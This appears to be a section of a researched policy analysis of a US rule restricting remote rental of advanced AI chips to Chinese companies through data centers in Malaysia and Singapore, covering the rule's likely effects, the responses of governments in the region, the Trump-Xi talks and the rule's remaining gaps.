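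Samuel Tan, the head of a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that money had "not fled the market, but has become more selective". He expects lenders to be wary of a project if most of its tenants are Chinese or if it can't show how it would follow the US rules. That is one consultant's impression, but it fits Reuters' report that lenders and investors were looking closely at operators' customer concentration, long-term contracts and cash flow.

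Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that US restrictions would weaken demand for AI computing in both existing and new data centers, 박 reports. He said Malaysia would be the most exposed, with some effect on Thailand and Indonesia. Bloomberg published his comments two days before BIS released the rule's text, so he wasn't assessing the threshold or the recommender exemption, both of which should soften the effect.

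### How much Chinese AI companies rent abroad

Leading Chinese companies clearly used rented chips to train models. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among those doing so in Southeast Asia, as 황 notes. The share of Chinese AI computing that takes place abroad is much harder to estimate, because that would require details of rental contracts that neither side normally publishes.

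In January 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance planned to spend about $5.5 billion that year on AI chips in China and $6.8 billion on AI computing abroad. If so, more than half of the money was for use outside China. But this was a plan for a single year at a company with hundreds of millions of foreign users. A company such as DeepSeek, which doesn't run a service like TikTok, could divide its spending very differently.

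Chinese cloud providers and AI developers tried to secure more Nvidia computing power overseas before the rule arrived, according to a November 12 Reuters report that 황 cites. The report does not show how much they got. A contract alone would not have helped them much, because the 90-day transition covers only services that were already running.

A customer that succeeded in time and had 10,000 H100s running on November 18 could use 21.6 million chip-hours over the next 90 days, almost eight times what DeepSeek reported using to train DeepSeek-V3. It could keep the finished model whatever BIS decided about the license.

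### The alternatives to renting

A Chinese company can try to buy H200s for use in China under the terms BIS introduced in January. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that there had been a "paucity of orders" for them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed the shortage of orders to China's effort to build its own chip industry.

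The low orders may have other causes. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs authorities had told their agents that H200s were not permitted, so Beijing may have discouraged companies that wanted them. The American terms also make the chips slower and more expensive to obtain. Companies that could rent newer Blackwell chips in Malaysia also had less reason to buy H200s. If renting was an important reason, orders should rise after February, once the rule takes full effect.

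Chinese chips are the obvious long-term substitute. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind", and President Trump claimed in a Fox News interview that Blackwell was about ten years ahead of other chips (Diniar, 2026, *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok*). Published speeds don't support a ten-year gap. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, which is roughly four-fifths that of Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, and about a third that of the B200, a Blackwell chip.

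Huawei's production capacity has been a more serious limit. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. At 12,500 TPP each, those chips would total 2.5 billion TPP, about the same as the 8-bit total for the 70,000 GB300s that the United States allowed G42 and Humain to buy between them. Huawei has since tried to expand production, and Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026.

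Changing chips also means changing software, because developers have written most of their training programs for Nvidia chips. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for the training, while still using Huawei's to run the model. Chinese developers have had more than a year to improve since then, but a company that loses its rented chips in February can't wait for developers to adapt its software and fix such problems.

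Small developers can realistically rent below the threshold, but this is a poor option for very large companies. To replace 100,000 H100s in groups of no more than 757, a company would need 133 unconnected sites, more than the number of data centers in Malaysia. Renting in the United States, where the rule doesn't apply, would be simpler. But the House has already voted to let the government block such rentals, so a Chinese company that moved its main training there would risk losing access.

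### Malaysia and Singapore

On November 12, before the rule came out, Malaysia's government said it was considering a law to oversee data centers and their use of high-performance chips, according to 박. Such a law could fill the gap in officials' own records and let Malaysia decide for itself which tenants to allow.

After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the Malaysian trade ministry had the country's investment agency tell data-center operators not to host these companies, lease space to them or provide them services. Mustaffa quotes the ministry as saying Malaysia would not be "a channel to circumvent export controls". Formally, this goes further than the American listing, which controls goods, software and technology but not the leasing of space.

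However, the instruction covers only seven named companies, so an operator can follow it while renting thousands of chips to another Chinese customer. The ministry promised action against anyone who had broken the law, but Malaysian law doesn't prohibit such rentals. CNA reports the government's position that data centers must comply with the US rules, but that position doesn't specify who will check compliance.

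Singapore's digital and trade ministries said they were talking to affected companies, discussing the rule's scope with US officials and exploring "trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to EconoTimes. The phrase could mean an exclusion from the country license like the one for American companies, or faster approval for operators that meet agreed security standards. BIS could grant either when it revises the rule after the comment period. Either would help a Singaporean operator serve a European bank from Johor, but it would still need the data-center license to serve a large Chinese customer.

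Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed shows what a partner government can enforce under its own laws. ABC News reports that the authorities looked into "potential false declarations" about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. Lying about where a server is going can be an offense in Singapore regardless of US law. An operator that openly rents the server to a company in Shenzhen has made no false declaration, so Singapore would find it much harder to pursue such a case on Washington's behalf.

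### China's response and the Shenzhen talks

Two Chinese ministries condemned the rule on November 17. A foreign ministry spokesperson called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for American laws that apply to companies in other countries. That is a central feature of this rule, because BIS requires a Malaysian operator, for example, to get permission before serving a Chinese customer.

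China's commerce ministry said the country would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry named no particular measure and said it hoped to settle the matter through consultation.

China had an easy way to retaliate. In 2025 it suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and it could let that suspension expire as scheduled in late November 2026. Manufacturers use the three materials in chips, night-vision equipment and ammunition. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, on why Beijing might hold back. She said Chinese officials blamed the new restrictions partly on divisions within the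 US administration and saw Trump as their best chance of preventing more.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and they had more time to talk at a dinner. Diniar reports that Trump told Fox News they had discussed AI all evening. It isn't clear from Trump's or Bessent's reported remarks whether Xi raised the rule itself. The summit produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026).

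Trump's comments afterward leave room for a bargain. When a reporter asked the next day whether he might ease the chip restrictions, Trump said the two sides were discussing "a very comprehensive deal", according to AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026). He added that he wanted only older chips to go to China and wouldn't mind if none did. In the Fox News interview, he suggested he might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once Nvidia had something newer.

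A decision to allow Blackwell sales to China would not by itself change the data-center license requirement. Unless BIS amended the rule, a Chinese company could be allowed to buy a chip that a Malaysian operator would still need a license to rent to it on a large scale. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce lasts until January 10, 2027. Both dates fall before the comment period closes, so BIS could still be considering changes to the rule when the two governments decide what to trade.

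### Does the rule close the largest gap?

Lawler has called remote access "a real tool to sidestep" US export restrictions, ABC News reports, and Moolenaar welcomed the rule for similar reasons. The evidence that renting chips mattered is fairly strong, since China's leading developers trained models on rented chips that they couldn't legally buy. On November 20, Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed".

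That was one day after the rule took effect, when existing customers still had almost three months of service left. Bessent's statement is better read as describing the policy than its results. The results will also depend on how many licenses BIS grants. The rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers face more safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*).

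Smuggling may have been a larger gap than renting. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Without a comparable figure for rentals, nobody can rank the two with much confidence. A better claim is that the rule closes the largest legal gap. Companies with lawyers and public shareholders could use that gap openly, but would hesitate to buy smuggled chips.

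### Is it too late, or too weak?

Bessent had complained that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. The same complaint applies to the rule, which BIS issued a year after the *Financial Times* described Alibaba's and ByteDance's training abroad and ten months after the House passed Lawler's bill. Companies had time to train models that they will keep whatever BIS later decides about licenses. BIS can reasonably answer that controlling future training is still useful, because developers replace their models every few months and newer models need more computing power.

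William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, told China Money Network that Democrats were signaling that they would push hard for strict controls on advanced chips when the new Congress meets in January. Senators have already proposed bills that would let Congress review licenses for sales to China, have the Commerce Department track chips after delivery, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News.

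An earlier version of the plan was stricter, according to a report in The Information relayed by 황. It would have required a country license for Norway and South Africa as well as the five countries in the final rule. American operators could have avoided that license only by blocking remote access from China and similar countries, whereas the final rule requires only a report from the supplier.

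Leaving out Norway and South Africa has a limited effect, because the data-center license applies there anyway and the Secretary of Commerce can add countries later. Dropping the condition on American operators has a clearer effect, because an American company in Johor can rent up to 333 B200s to a Chinese customer without a license. The earlier version would apparently have prevented this.

### Does it help Chinese chipmakers?

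The main argument against strict controls is that they create customers for Huawei. 박 notes that Jensen Huang opposed limits on exports of advanced AI chips while he ran Nvidia, and according to 황, the company opposed more regulation of overseas data centers. Trump made part of this argument four days after his administration released the rule, saying that if the United States didn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves."

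An episode in Malaysia supports this concern. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI processors, and the government withdrew the statement the next day. Malaysia was evidently willing to consider a Chinese supplier, but the quick reversal suggests that American disapproval mattered more. BIS had also warned companies that month that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, even outside China, so a Malaysian operator that replaced its Nvidia chips with Ascends could still face legal problems.

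For Chinese customers, the argument depends on whether demand or manufacturing capacity limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes, a company that loses its rented Nvidia chips can't add much to those sales in the short run. But it can bid up the price, which would give Huawei and its suppliers more money and more reason to build capacity. The rule could then slow Chinese AI companies for a few years while strengthening the industry that eventually supplies them.

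The rule costs Nvidia little as long as demand for its chips exceeds supply, because a server that can't be used for a Chinese tenant in Johor can go to an American or Japanese company instead. Nvidia would lose more if supply caught up with demand.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the administration wants the world to adopt American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes". The data-center license is fairly consistent with that aim, because operators can still use American chips for everyone except large customers from China and the other listed places. The country license is less consistent with it. A Malaysian hospital that wants its own AI server has to wait for BIS even if it has never had a Chinese customer, and each delay gives the hospital a reason to consider Huawei.
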